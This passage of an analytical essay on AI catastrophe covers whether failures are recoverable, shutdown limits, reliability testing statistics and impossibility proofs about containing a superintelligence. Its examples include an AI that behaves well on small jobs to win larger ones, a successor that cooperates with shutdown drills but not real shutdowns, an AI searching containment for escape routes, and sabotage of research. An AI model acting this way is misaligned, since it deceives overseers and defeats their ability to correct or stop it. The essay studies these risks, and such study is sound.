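An off switch belongs to the fifth barrier. Sienicki and Sienicki call it a practical safeguard in many settings, since an operator can disconnect a model that runs on known machines. It works if people notice the danger in time, can find the parts responsible and can stop them without causing something worse. The last condition may fail first. An organisation whose hospitals or payments depend on an AI can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch it off, but doing so could cause more harm than leaving it on. Switching off the AI also doesn't undo what people and other programs have already done with its output.

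The paper uses the word "permanent" strictly. A society that has not recovered after fifty years might recover after eighty, so anyone who says it never will has to explain what would prevent recovery. People live all over the world, many of them depend only partly on modern infrastructure, and a viable future wouldn't require rebuilding today's institutions. It is fair to require this explanation, which accounts of AI catastrophe often omit.

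With a hostile superintelligence, though, the explanation is fairly easy. Unlike an earthquake, an AI that caused a catastrophe and is still running might try to stop people from rebuilding, for the same reason it had to resist being switched off. The sixth barrier therefore helps a great deal after an accident that has ended, but much less after a takeover, unless people have also managed to disable the AI.

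### Slow adoption and ordinary defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will get that far. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and remained under human control. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to restructure around them. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their factories around it.

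Where mistakes can cause serious harm, the need for safety slows development further. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that an AI will have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. A robot that robbed a shop when told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would be switched off and redesigned long before it ran a factory.

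"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but distinguishes capability from power, which it defines as the ability to change one's surroundings. It favours preventing AI from gaining dangerous power over trying to align an AI that already has it. Most of the defences it recommends are familiar measures outside the AI itself that work against both criminals and misaligned AI, such as better cybersecurity, stronger protection for critical infrastructure, and screening of orders for what someone would need to make a biological weapon.

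The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends that governments build resilience, meaning the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. It sorts the measures into four groups. The first protects institutions that help society absorb any shock, such as a free press. The second builds up expertise, research and transparency. The third sets up early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth promotes competition, open models and a variety of regulators. According to the essay, the first three groups are likely to help whatever happens. It acknowledges that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advises governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

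Narayanan and Kapoor have since adjusted their position without abandoning it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say they should have made clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse harms, and that policymakers will have to react quickly to effects nobody can foresee. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that governments can improve resilience without extraordinary powers such as restricting what companies may release. But it also notes that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, which is a problem for a view that relies on it. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build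 better AI systems.

People who expect fast progress can also support resilience. In a February 2026 speech, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called resilience a core safety strategy and said that early superintelligence might be a couple of years away, according to Forbes India's *Data centres to hold more intellectual capacity than humans by 2028*.

This makes a good case that most AI failures will be survivable, including many that are expensive and frightening, but it is weaker on the failure that the one-try argument is about. Narayanan says in the keynote that he isn't worried about recursive self-improvement, because no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. That may be right about work, but slow adoption only limits how quickly people give power to an AI. An AI that took power by breaking into computers wouldn't have to wait for companies to reorganise.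 For that case, the original essay relies on its outside defences and on the belief that AI will not become much more capable than people who are using AI themselves. It also leaves out military AI, where people might deliberately hand over a great deal of power.

### When gradual change helps

A LessWrong post titled *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Gradual effects early on are weak evidence that later effects will also be gradual. Even if they are, gradual change helps only if people notice and correct faults faster than new ones accumulate. If ten faults appear each month and people fix eight, the backlog will grow by 24 in a year.

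Sienicki and Sienicki describe this by comparing the interval between important changes in the AI systems people use with the time people need to assess a change and respond properly. If important changes come every four months and a response takes a year, three arrive in the time it takes to deal with one, so institutions can fall behind even while they are improving.

The mismatch doesn't prove that anyone is in danger, as the paper points out. Existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or developers may hold a system back until the safeguards are ready. AI could also speed up defence as well as the growth of the threat. But keeping pace is not enough if the safeguards were too weak to begin with.

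The faults that accumulate are also mostly hard to see, because people fix the ones they notice. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule that an AI must prove itself in minor jobs will catch the robot that robs the shop, but not an AI that behaves well in minor jobs in order to get a major one, like a borrower who repays ten dollars to be trusted with a billion. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats such deception as an important engineering problem. They point out that AI also helps to detect deception, and that defenders can examine the inside of the system. Whether that is enough depends on whether detection improves as fast as concealment, and we can't infer that from how long factories took to adopt electricity.

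A change can even do harm because it is gradual. If an organisation hands its work to an AI over ten years, each step may be sensible and easy to reverse at the time, but by the end the people who knew how to do the work have retired. A sudden change of the same size would probably have met more resistance.

### Conditions for a recoverable failure

So far, people have recovered from AI failures while they still held nearly all the power. Their ability to recover from a later failure depends on conditions they can at least partly observe beforehand.

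The most important factor is how power is spread. A good measure is how much computing power, money and military equipment would remain in reliable hands if every copy of one model turned against people. This is better than counting the companies that sell AI, because systems built on the same model may share its flaws. If most of those resources would remain in reliable hands, that model doesn't have a unilateral advantage. It would still be necessary to check whether several models failing together would have one.

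Speed is easier to measure. Developers know how much time passes between releases of systems with important new capabilities, and they can record how long it takes to evaluate each system and repair the faults they find. If evaluation and repair take longer than the time between releases, and the difference is growing, developers are relying on whatever safety margin they started with.

The useful measure of detection is the time between the start of a fault and its discovery. Developers could estimate it by planting harmless faults and timing how long their monitoring takes to find them. This will underestimate the time for real faults, because a planted fault isn't concealed unless someone designs it to be.

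Operators need to practice shutting an AI down. An operator who has switched one off and run the service without it for a week knows much more than one who has only a written procedure. The exercise would show whether anyone can find all the copies, who has the authority to stop them, and whether the fallback works without the AI's help.

These conditions can conflict. Releasing a powerful model openly spreads power, but nobody can switch off all the copies afterwards. Keeping it in one company's data centres makes shutdown easier but concentrates power. A successful shutdown drill is evidence only about the system tested, so people would have to repeat it with every more capable successor. A successor that could tell a drill from a real shutdown would have every reason to cooperate with the drill.

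## How reliable a system must be when no failure is allowed

When people cannot recover from a failure, they have to prevent it. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker demand 100% security, the strictest standard, based on a comparison between AI safety and cybersecurity. Network defenders try to reduce the number of successful attacks. If an attack succeeds, somebody loses money or privacy, and the defenders can do better next time. Most attacks also succeed only in part, so a thief may steal a few records and miss the rest. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that the failure of a superintelligent system would be total and would leave no chance to try again.

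They argue from history that nobody can meet this standard. People have picked locks, escaped from the most secure prisons, forged money and assassinated guarded leaders, and every safeguard invented over thousands of years has eventually failed. They call this the Fundamental Theorem of Security, and say that if a security system hasn't failed yet, "just wait longer". Yampolskiy (2018) makes the same claim in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*.

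The claim that every safeguard eventually fails is a generalisation from examples, not a theorem, and no evidence could refute it, because a system that still works might fail later. The examples show that each kind of safeguard has failed somewhere, not that every individual safeguard fails. Burglars have picked many locks, but most locks are scrapped without ever being picked. The safeguards on a superintelligence only have to last as long as people need them.

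Near the end of their paper, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker concede that we can hope for a "probabilistically safe system" at best. They mean this as bad news, but it replaces the impossible demand that a system never fail with the question of how unlikely failure must be.

### How small risks add up

The idea that waiting long enough brings disaster resembles a mathematical result called gambler's ruin. A gambler with $10 who bets $1 at a time on a fair coin against a casino with unlimited money may be ahead for years, but will eventually go broke with probability 1. The gambler has to stop after losing everything, while the casino can keep playing through any losing streak.

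The result depends on the odds, though. If the gambler wins each bet with probability 0.6, the chance of ever going broke is (0.4/0.6)^10, or about 1.7%, even if the game never ends. A gambler with an edge usually builds up enough winnings to cover later losing streaks.

If a single failure ends everything and the chance of failure each year is p, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of failure each year | Survival over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
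|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A 1% risk of failure each year leaves only about a 37% chance of getting through a century without one. Raising that chance to 99% would require cutting the yearly risk to about 1 in 10,000.

The number of systems matters as much as the number of years. If a hundred dangerous systems each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is about 1% a year. If they share flaws, they will tend to fail together, which makes a year with any failure less likely but makes the failure worse, because several systems may fail at once.

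### When the risk rises or falls

All of this assumes that p stays the same. If the risk is instead 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total risk never exceeds about 2%, so the system has about a 98% chance of never failing.

As long as no single year brings certain failure, the chance of surviving forever is above zero if the yearly risks add up to a finite total, and zero if they don't. Even when eventual failure is certain, it can take a very long time. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the total grows without limit, so the system is certain to fail eventually. But its chance of surviving the first century is about 95%, and its chance of survival stays above 50% for more than 10^29 years.

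The risk can also rise over time. An annual risk that starts at 1 in 10,000 and doubles every year leaves a 90% chance of surviving ten years, but only about a 7% chance of surviving fourteen. People could learn very little about the later risk from an excellent safety record in the early years.

A forecast of long-run survival needs both the current failure rate and whether it is rising or falling. For AI, the rate could plausibly move either way, since systems keep getting more capable while safety research also improves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from every later AI system. A short delay adds a lot of safety if that research is productive, but keeping the danger below the same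 limit can take years of delay if the research is weak. Under a particular assumption about how productive the research is, the model gives a 75% chance of catastrophe in a full-speed benchmark and 8% on a slower path. Nobody knows the true productivity, so the gap between those figures is better read as an indication of how much could depend on it than as a forecast.

### What a clean test record can prove

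If the risk of failure must be no higher than 1 in 10,000, somebody has to check that a system meets that limit. The obvious way is to test the system many times and see whether it fails.

Suppose a system passes n trials without a failure. If its chance of failing each trial is p, the chance of this clean record was (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually treat a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 100 clean trials, the bound is about 3%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if the system fails once.

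When the target is a yearly risk, each trial is a year of operation. Instead of running one system for 30,000 years, which is impossible, a company could run 30,000 copies for one year. This works well for faults that strike copies at random, but badly for a flaw that all the copies share and that appears only in circumstances none of them has met, because the copies are then closer to one trial than to 30,000.

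Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that should have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once could still expect to wait 114 years for a single failure, which would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

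The two NASA researchers then considered a shortcut in which testers repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

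Systems that seldom have to do anything are an exception. If a program receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. Similar testing might help with an AI that rarely has a chance to do serious harm, provided developers can simulate those chances quickly and the AI treats the simulations as real.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different argument. A tester who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without a failure should assign a probability of t/(t + s) to it running for at least another s hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and a 10% chance of another 9,000. For an even chance of another billion hours without a failure, the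 tester must first watch a billion.

A tester can claim higher reliability by starting with good reasons for confidence, such as the developer's record, but that record is usually short. If a method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects and there is no other evidence, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore justify about 92% confidence, which is respectable for most purposes but far too low when no failure is allowed.

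Repairs bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures usually appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out takes another long period of testing.

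*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but also notes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

Very reliable software is still possible. Littlewood and Strigini mention telephone switches in the United States that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by using a great many of them for years, and with a critical try they need to know how reliable the system is before they start.

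Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the problem about twenty years later and found that their basic message still held. Cheap computers had made it possible to simulate enormous numbers of tests, but that shifted the doubt to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software that checked the results was correct. They also complained that readers had wrongly credited them with proposing a fixed limit on the reliability anyone could demonstrate. They think the limit varies with the system and the available evidence.

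Their later paper gives a better answer than testing can to the objection that any system will fail if people wait long enough. Some evidence, such as a careful check that a program contains no bugs, helps show whether the program is perfect rather than how often it fails. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a program has no dangerous fault and a 10% chance that it has one that causes disaster at a rate of 1% a year. The chance of surviving a century is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37, or about 94%, and over longer periods it never falls below 90%.

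Most of the risk from an AI's motives may be present from the start, rather than arising anew each year. If a system either wants to take over or doesn't, running it longer adds little risk, and the survival table would lose much of its force. This argument wouldn't apply if the system's motives changed as it learned, or if developers replaced it every few months with a new system whose motives were also uncertain.

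### When tests differ from real use

The bound of 3/n holds only if the trials are representative, meaning that the system meets the same mixture of situations in testing as in use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a reliability figure applies only to a program in a particular environment. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, even for ordinary software, which does not detect that it is being tested.

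Suppose a fraction w of the situations in real use are of a kind that testing never covered. The tests provide no information about those situations, so the system could fail in all of them. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is then roughly 3/n + w. If one situation in a thousand is new, the bound can't fall below 1 in 1,000, even after a billion clean trials.

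For a superintelligence, the new situations include the most important one, a real chance to take over. Thirty thousand trials without a failure would be good evidence that it doesn't make a certain kind of mistake in the conditions tested, but almost no evidence about whether it would turn against people given the chance. To apply the test results to that situation, developers need some further reason to believe that the AI will behave the same way in both, perhaps because they understand its motives. That reason will be much less certain than the statistics, and the final estimate can't be more certain than that reason.

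### When the calculation itself is wrong

Developers may try to calculate the risk from theory if they can't measure it. But then the calculation could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report giving a one in a billion chance of catastrophe really gives the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

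P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million. This accounts for nearly all of the overall risk, which is about a thousand times the report's estimate.

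Experts probably make serious mistakes more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a wrong dose can kill a patient.

Their main example is the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. One calculation put the risk from an accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York, below two in a billion a year. The calculation had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance that the argument failed somewhere. It did have a gap, because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, and people could only observe a planet that had survived.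 Two researchers noticed this after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, so the mistake did no harm, but nobody knew that during those five years.

Physicists had faced the same difficulty when they calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. The difficulty is greater when the claimed probability is extremely small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference in Oxford of collider risks below 10^-40. No human argument is nearly reliable enough to support that figure on its own.

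Independent arguments make a safety case much more reliable, because all of them would have to fail before the danger could be real. A later study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could make a dangerous black hole gave three. Several theories imply that such a black hole would decay almost at once. If it didn't, it would probably carry an electric charge. The Earth would then have stopped similar natural black holes long ago, and it has survived. If that was wrong too, natural black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

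The same reasoning applies to AI, with less extreme numbers. Suppose a developer calculates that a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If there is a 1% chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and the yearly risk is 10% if so, the risk in the first year is about 1 in 900. Over a century, the risk is about 2%, which is lower than the survival table would suggest for a yearly risk of 1 in 900. A bad mistake would make catastrophe almost certain within the century, but there is only a 1% chance that the developer made one. The other 1% is the risk over the century if the calculation is right.

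Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument also lowers an extremely high risk estimate, just as it raises an extremely low one. If an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk is 30%, the overall risk is about 85%. That is still terrible, but anyone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe close to 100% needs to be as sure of their reasoning as someone who puts it close to zero.

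### Whether safety measures could make the failure worse

If failure is certain, safety work might do more harm than good. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne illustrate this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With chalk she would still fall, but from higher up, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle now.

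Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur, where a failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make it likely that AI will be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

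It follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, because the argument seems sound but its conclusion is hard to believe, and they discuss three ways to resolve it.

An optimist rejects the first premise and expects safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a physical off switch. They add that precision is harder than destruction, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the wall. Using AI to improve safety might keep it roughly level with the danger, but safety could still fail if the danger temporarily pulled ahead.

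Another option is to reduce the harm a failure causes. The philosophers doubt that this would work against the largest disasters, because deaths can't be reversed. But they think some measures both prevent failures and reduce the harm from them, and that these could be worth having even if AI systems become more powerful.

The last objection is that we should also consider the failures after the first one. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but people should still save it. The philosophers answer that nobody can be sure the later AI disasters will happen regardless, and that an early one might make them less likely.

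A small early disaster is worth having only if it persuades people to give up dangerous AI for good. Let r be the chance that it does, and let q be the chance that safety measures prevent the great disaster. Suppose the great disaster is D times as bad as the small one and is certain if neither of these things happens. Without the measures, the small disaster happens, and the expected harm is 1 + (1 − r)D. With them, it does not, and the expected harm is (1 − q)D. The measures are therefore better whenever r − q is less than 1/D. If D is enormous, the measures are better roughly when they are at least as likely to prevent the great disaster as a small disaster is to make people stop.

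The first premise assumes that failure is certain by setting q to zero. The three replies to optimism don't establish this. They show that perfect reliability is hard to reach, but the halving example shows that people can have a good chance of surviving without it. The second premise also stops being true above some height. Once a fall would kill everyone, a later fall is no worse, and delaying it gives people more years to live and perhaps to find a way down.

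The argument also applies only to measures that resemble a climber's chalk. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper objected that many safety advocates mainly want a pause, which would keep the climber from going higher. The paper mentions a ban on certain kinds of research as a possible consequence of its argument.

A technique that makes an AI reliable enough to sell, but not reliable enough to trust with power, may bring in money and speed up the development of a more dangerous AI. So developers can't tell whether a safety measure helps overall just by showing that it reduces accidents today.

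### Oversight that has to last for thousands of years

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) describe four ways humanity could survive: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable any AI whose goals would lead it to do so. They call the last one oversight. They argue that arbitrarily powerful AI would require arbitrarily reliable oversight, and that any safeguard's fallible parts limit its reliability.

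Their time frame is a few thousand years, which makes the standard very high. A 99% chance of lasting 3,000 years requires a yearly risk of failure of no more than about 1 in 300,000, and even a 90% chance requires no more than about 1 in 28,000. No test of the kind described above could establish either figure in advance.

It isn't clear that anyone has to establish in advance that an oversight system will work for 3,000 years. The first system only has to work until the people running it can replace it with something better, and the same applies to each replacement. The total risk stays small if each replacement is enough of an improvement, but not if developers use every gain in safety as a reason to build something more powerful. The argument for requiring such high reliability is persuasive about a world in which people keep taking the same risk for millennia, but it doesn't show that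 they must.

The four stories also work as layers, since humanity survives if any one of them comes true. If each had a 50% chance of succeeding after those before it had failed, the chance of destruction would be (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. Oversight can therefore be quite unreliable without making disaster likely, as long as the other layers are reasonably good and don't tend to fail for the same reasons.

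In a later reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept Leonard Dung's point that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, because there may be ways to survive that they haven't listed. They agree to add a fifth way, in which well-behaved AIs restrain dangerous ones. They doubt that the omissions matter much, and compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away. But people know those reasons from experience, and no one has experience of living alongside a superintelligence, so a list of ways to survive one is less likely to be complete.

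### Perfect or good enough

In the Scientific American opinion article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, philosopher and neuroscience researcher Tamlyn Hunt argues that a merely probable solution is unacceptable because a superintelligence will exploit any hole, however small. Hunt put this demand for perfection to Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety. Leike replied that nothing in the real world is perfect, but that some things are good enough and others aren't, and that the bar depends on how the technology develops. When Hunt asked what would happen if AI suddenly became superintelligent before anyone had a strong solution, Leike said that Hunt already knew the answer.

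Leike is right that perfection is the wrong standard. People accept some risk from every technology they use, and they would also face risks without AI. Even Yampolskiy sees some value in imperfect safety work. In the same article, he says it might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, though Hunt suggested the increase was more like one in a trillion to two in a trillion.

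Hunt's point about holes still matters because it affects containment and alignment differently. A lock that opens to one combination in a million is safe from someone who tries a few at random, but not from someone who can try them all. Similarly, a containment system that blocks 99.99% of possible escape routes might give almost no protection against an AI that can search for the rest. A 99.99% chance that the AI has no wish to escape is much more valuable, because an AI with no such wish won't search for holes. "Good enough" is therefore a more promising standard for alignment than for containment.

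Imperfect safeguards can also be enough when one mistake can't cause a catastrophe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that an AI is safe to use for research even if it sometimes gives wrong answers. The sketch assumes that the AI makes its errors exactly where they do the most harm, but argues that sabotaging a research programme would take a certain number of bad actions. Suppose it would take 50, and the AI produces 1,000 results. If developers can keep its error rate below 1%, it will make fewer than 10 errors, too few for sabotage. This depends on the error rate staying low enough outside the tests. It also offers no protection where a single action would be decisive, which gives developers a reason to arrange the work to avoid such situations.

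Leike didn't say what level of risk would be good enough, and statistics can't settle that. Littlewood and Strigini describe the choices engineers have when nobody can show that a system meets its requirement. Engineers can use it with limited confidence, decide not to use it, or accept a less demanding requirement. Littlewood and Strigini regard the last choice as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and they would rather people made it openly than overstated the technical evidence to justify it.

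## What mathematical proofs say about containing or aligning a superintelligence

Unlike testing, a proof can cover every case at once, so it would be an obvious way to secure a system that has to work the first time. But several of the best-known proofs in this field show that certain guarantees are impossible.

The most widely reported proof, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), applies a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

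### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that prints "hello", and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number with no stopping rule. It is often hard to tell which a program will do. For example, a program might check 4, 6, 8 and so on for an even number that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is false.

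The halting problem is to find one procedure that always determines correctly, in finite time, whether any given program will stop on any given input. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day.

Turing proved that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure, H, existed, someone could write a program G that takes any program's code as input and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code. If H predicts that it would stop, G runs for ever. If H predicts that it would run for ever, G stops. When G is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about at least one program.

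H might still be right about billions of other programs. Turing's proof only rules out a procedure that is right about all of them.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a procedure called Harm that always correctly determines whether a given program will harm people when run on a given input. They then describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and input I, runs T on I in isolation, and, once T finishes, takes an action known to harm people.

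HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if T stops, so applying Harm to HaltHarm would determine whether T stops, for any T and I. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and otherwise lets it act. That strategy would have to compute Harm, so they conclude that the containment problem has no computable solution.

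The proof rules out a controller that, for every possible program, blocks all harmful actions and no harmless ones. A controller that blocks everything would prevent all harm without predicting anything, but it wouldn't meet the proof's definition because it would also block harmless actions. People might still prove that a particular system is safe, or use a checker that rejects whatever it can't verify.

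The Max Planck Society's press release presented the result to the public more broadly, under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, although its text made the more careful claim that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm.

### Replies to the containment proof

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge soon replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Its main point is that developers need to understand the specific program they are working on, not every program anyone could write. Similarly, people have proved Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

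Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. CSER answers that being able to run any program is different from doing so. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but people choose what to work on for reasons, and developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. I think CSER is right about the logic. Whether anyone can build a superintelligence that people can verify is an engineering question, and CSER warns that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

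Even Yampolskiy, who thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

A more technical objection is that Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result, may not apply to containment. Under the theorem, no procedure can always detect a property that depends only on what a program computes, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that containment may also depend on how a program reaches its answer. A program could write a secret in its memory, erase it, and then give the same innocent output as a program that never touched the secret. Somebody watching the memory would learn the secret only from the first program, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Fox concludes that it remains open whether a general procedure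 exists for this stricter kind of containment, but expects that none does. The objection weakens the HaltHarm argument less, because that argument doesn't need Rice's theorem.

### A checker that may say no

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out what a cautious checker can achieve. The checker reads programs written by an AI and decides which ones may run, under the rule that no program may ever open a certain safe. Anyone who watches an unsafe program for long enough will catch it, because it opens the safe at some step. But watching can't show that a program will never open the safe, since the program might do so at the next step. If a program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens the safe when it finds one, certifying that program means proving the conjecture.

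The gatekeeper can keep out every unsafe program by admitting only those with a proof of safety. The eBPF verifier, for example, checks small programs that extend the core of an operating system and rejects any it can't prove safe.

A gatekeeper that never certifies an unsafe program will also reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to write a safe program that any given gatekeeper of this kind will reject. The program searches for the gatekeeper's proof that the program is safe, and opens the safe if it finds one. A proof would therefore make the program unsafe, so a reliable gatekeeper can never issue one. The search fails, the safe stays shut, and the gatekeeper has rejected a harmless program. Losing this program would not matter, but the gatekeeper would also have to reject a valuable AI that was too complicated to verify, and its owners might not accept that.

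A common reply to all these proofs is that real computers have limited memory. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it runs for more than 2^m steps without opening the safe, it has repeated a state and will never open it. In principle, a checker can always get the answer by running the program long enough, but 300 bits already allow about 10^90 states. Pérez-Acle also proves that no shortcut works on every program. If programs may run for up to T steps, a checker that is always right must spend roughly T steps on some of them, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

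### Systems designed for verification

Another approach is to build AIs from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose this in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, while accepting that no procedure can check every AI. They also want every system to stop after a limited number of steps. An ordinary neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers already does this, and someone could, in theory, check its output for each of the 2^L possible inputs of L bits.

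Since that would usually take far too long, they suggest a filter. A "judge" program checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. The guarantee is then trivial to prove, provided somebody can write the judge. But to judge a superintelligence's plans, the program would have to predict their effects in the world, which is most of the original problem. Running a language model in a loop as an agent also removes the guarantee that it will stop, unless developers add a limit.

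Melo, Máximo and colleagues published a version a year later, in 2025, with a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Halting does resolve the undecidability, but as the 2024 version makes clear, a computer may still take too long to answer a question that it can answer in principle, and the answer may be that the system is misaligned.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this approach certifies only one fixed system. If an AI can rewrite itself, no general procedure can determine from its present certificate whether the next version will still be safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can keep an automatic certificate. This argument applies Rice's theorem to changes in programs, so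 it has the same gap. Developers could build an AI that accepts only changes to itself that are proven safe. Such an AI would have to forgo many useful improvements, and Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality.

Checking alignment can be computationally hard even for a fixed system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that checking an alignment property on every input is NP-hard for ordinary feed-forward networks, so no known method is fast in all cases. The paper also acknowledges that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

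### Goals judged by their outcomes

Two papers from 2026 instead study what happens when people give a capable agent an imperfect description of what they want, and the agent pursues that description as well as it can.

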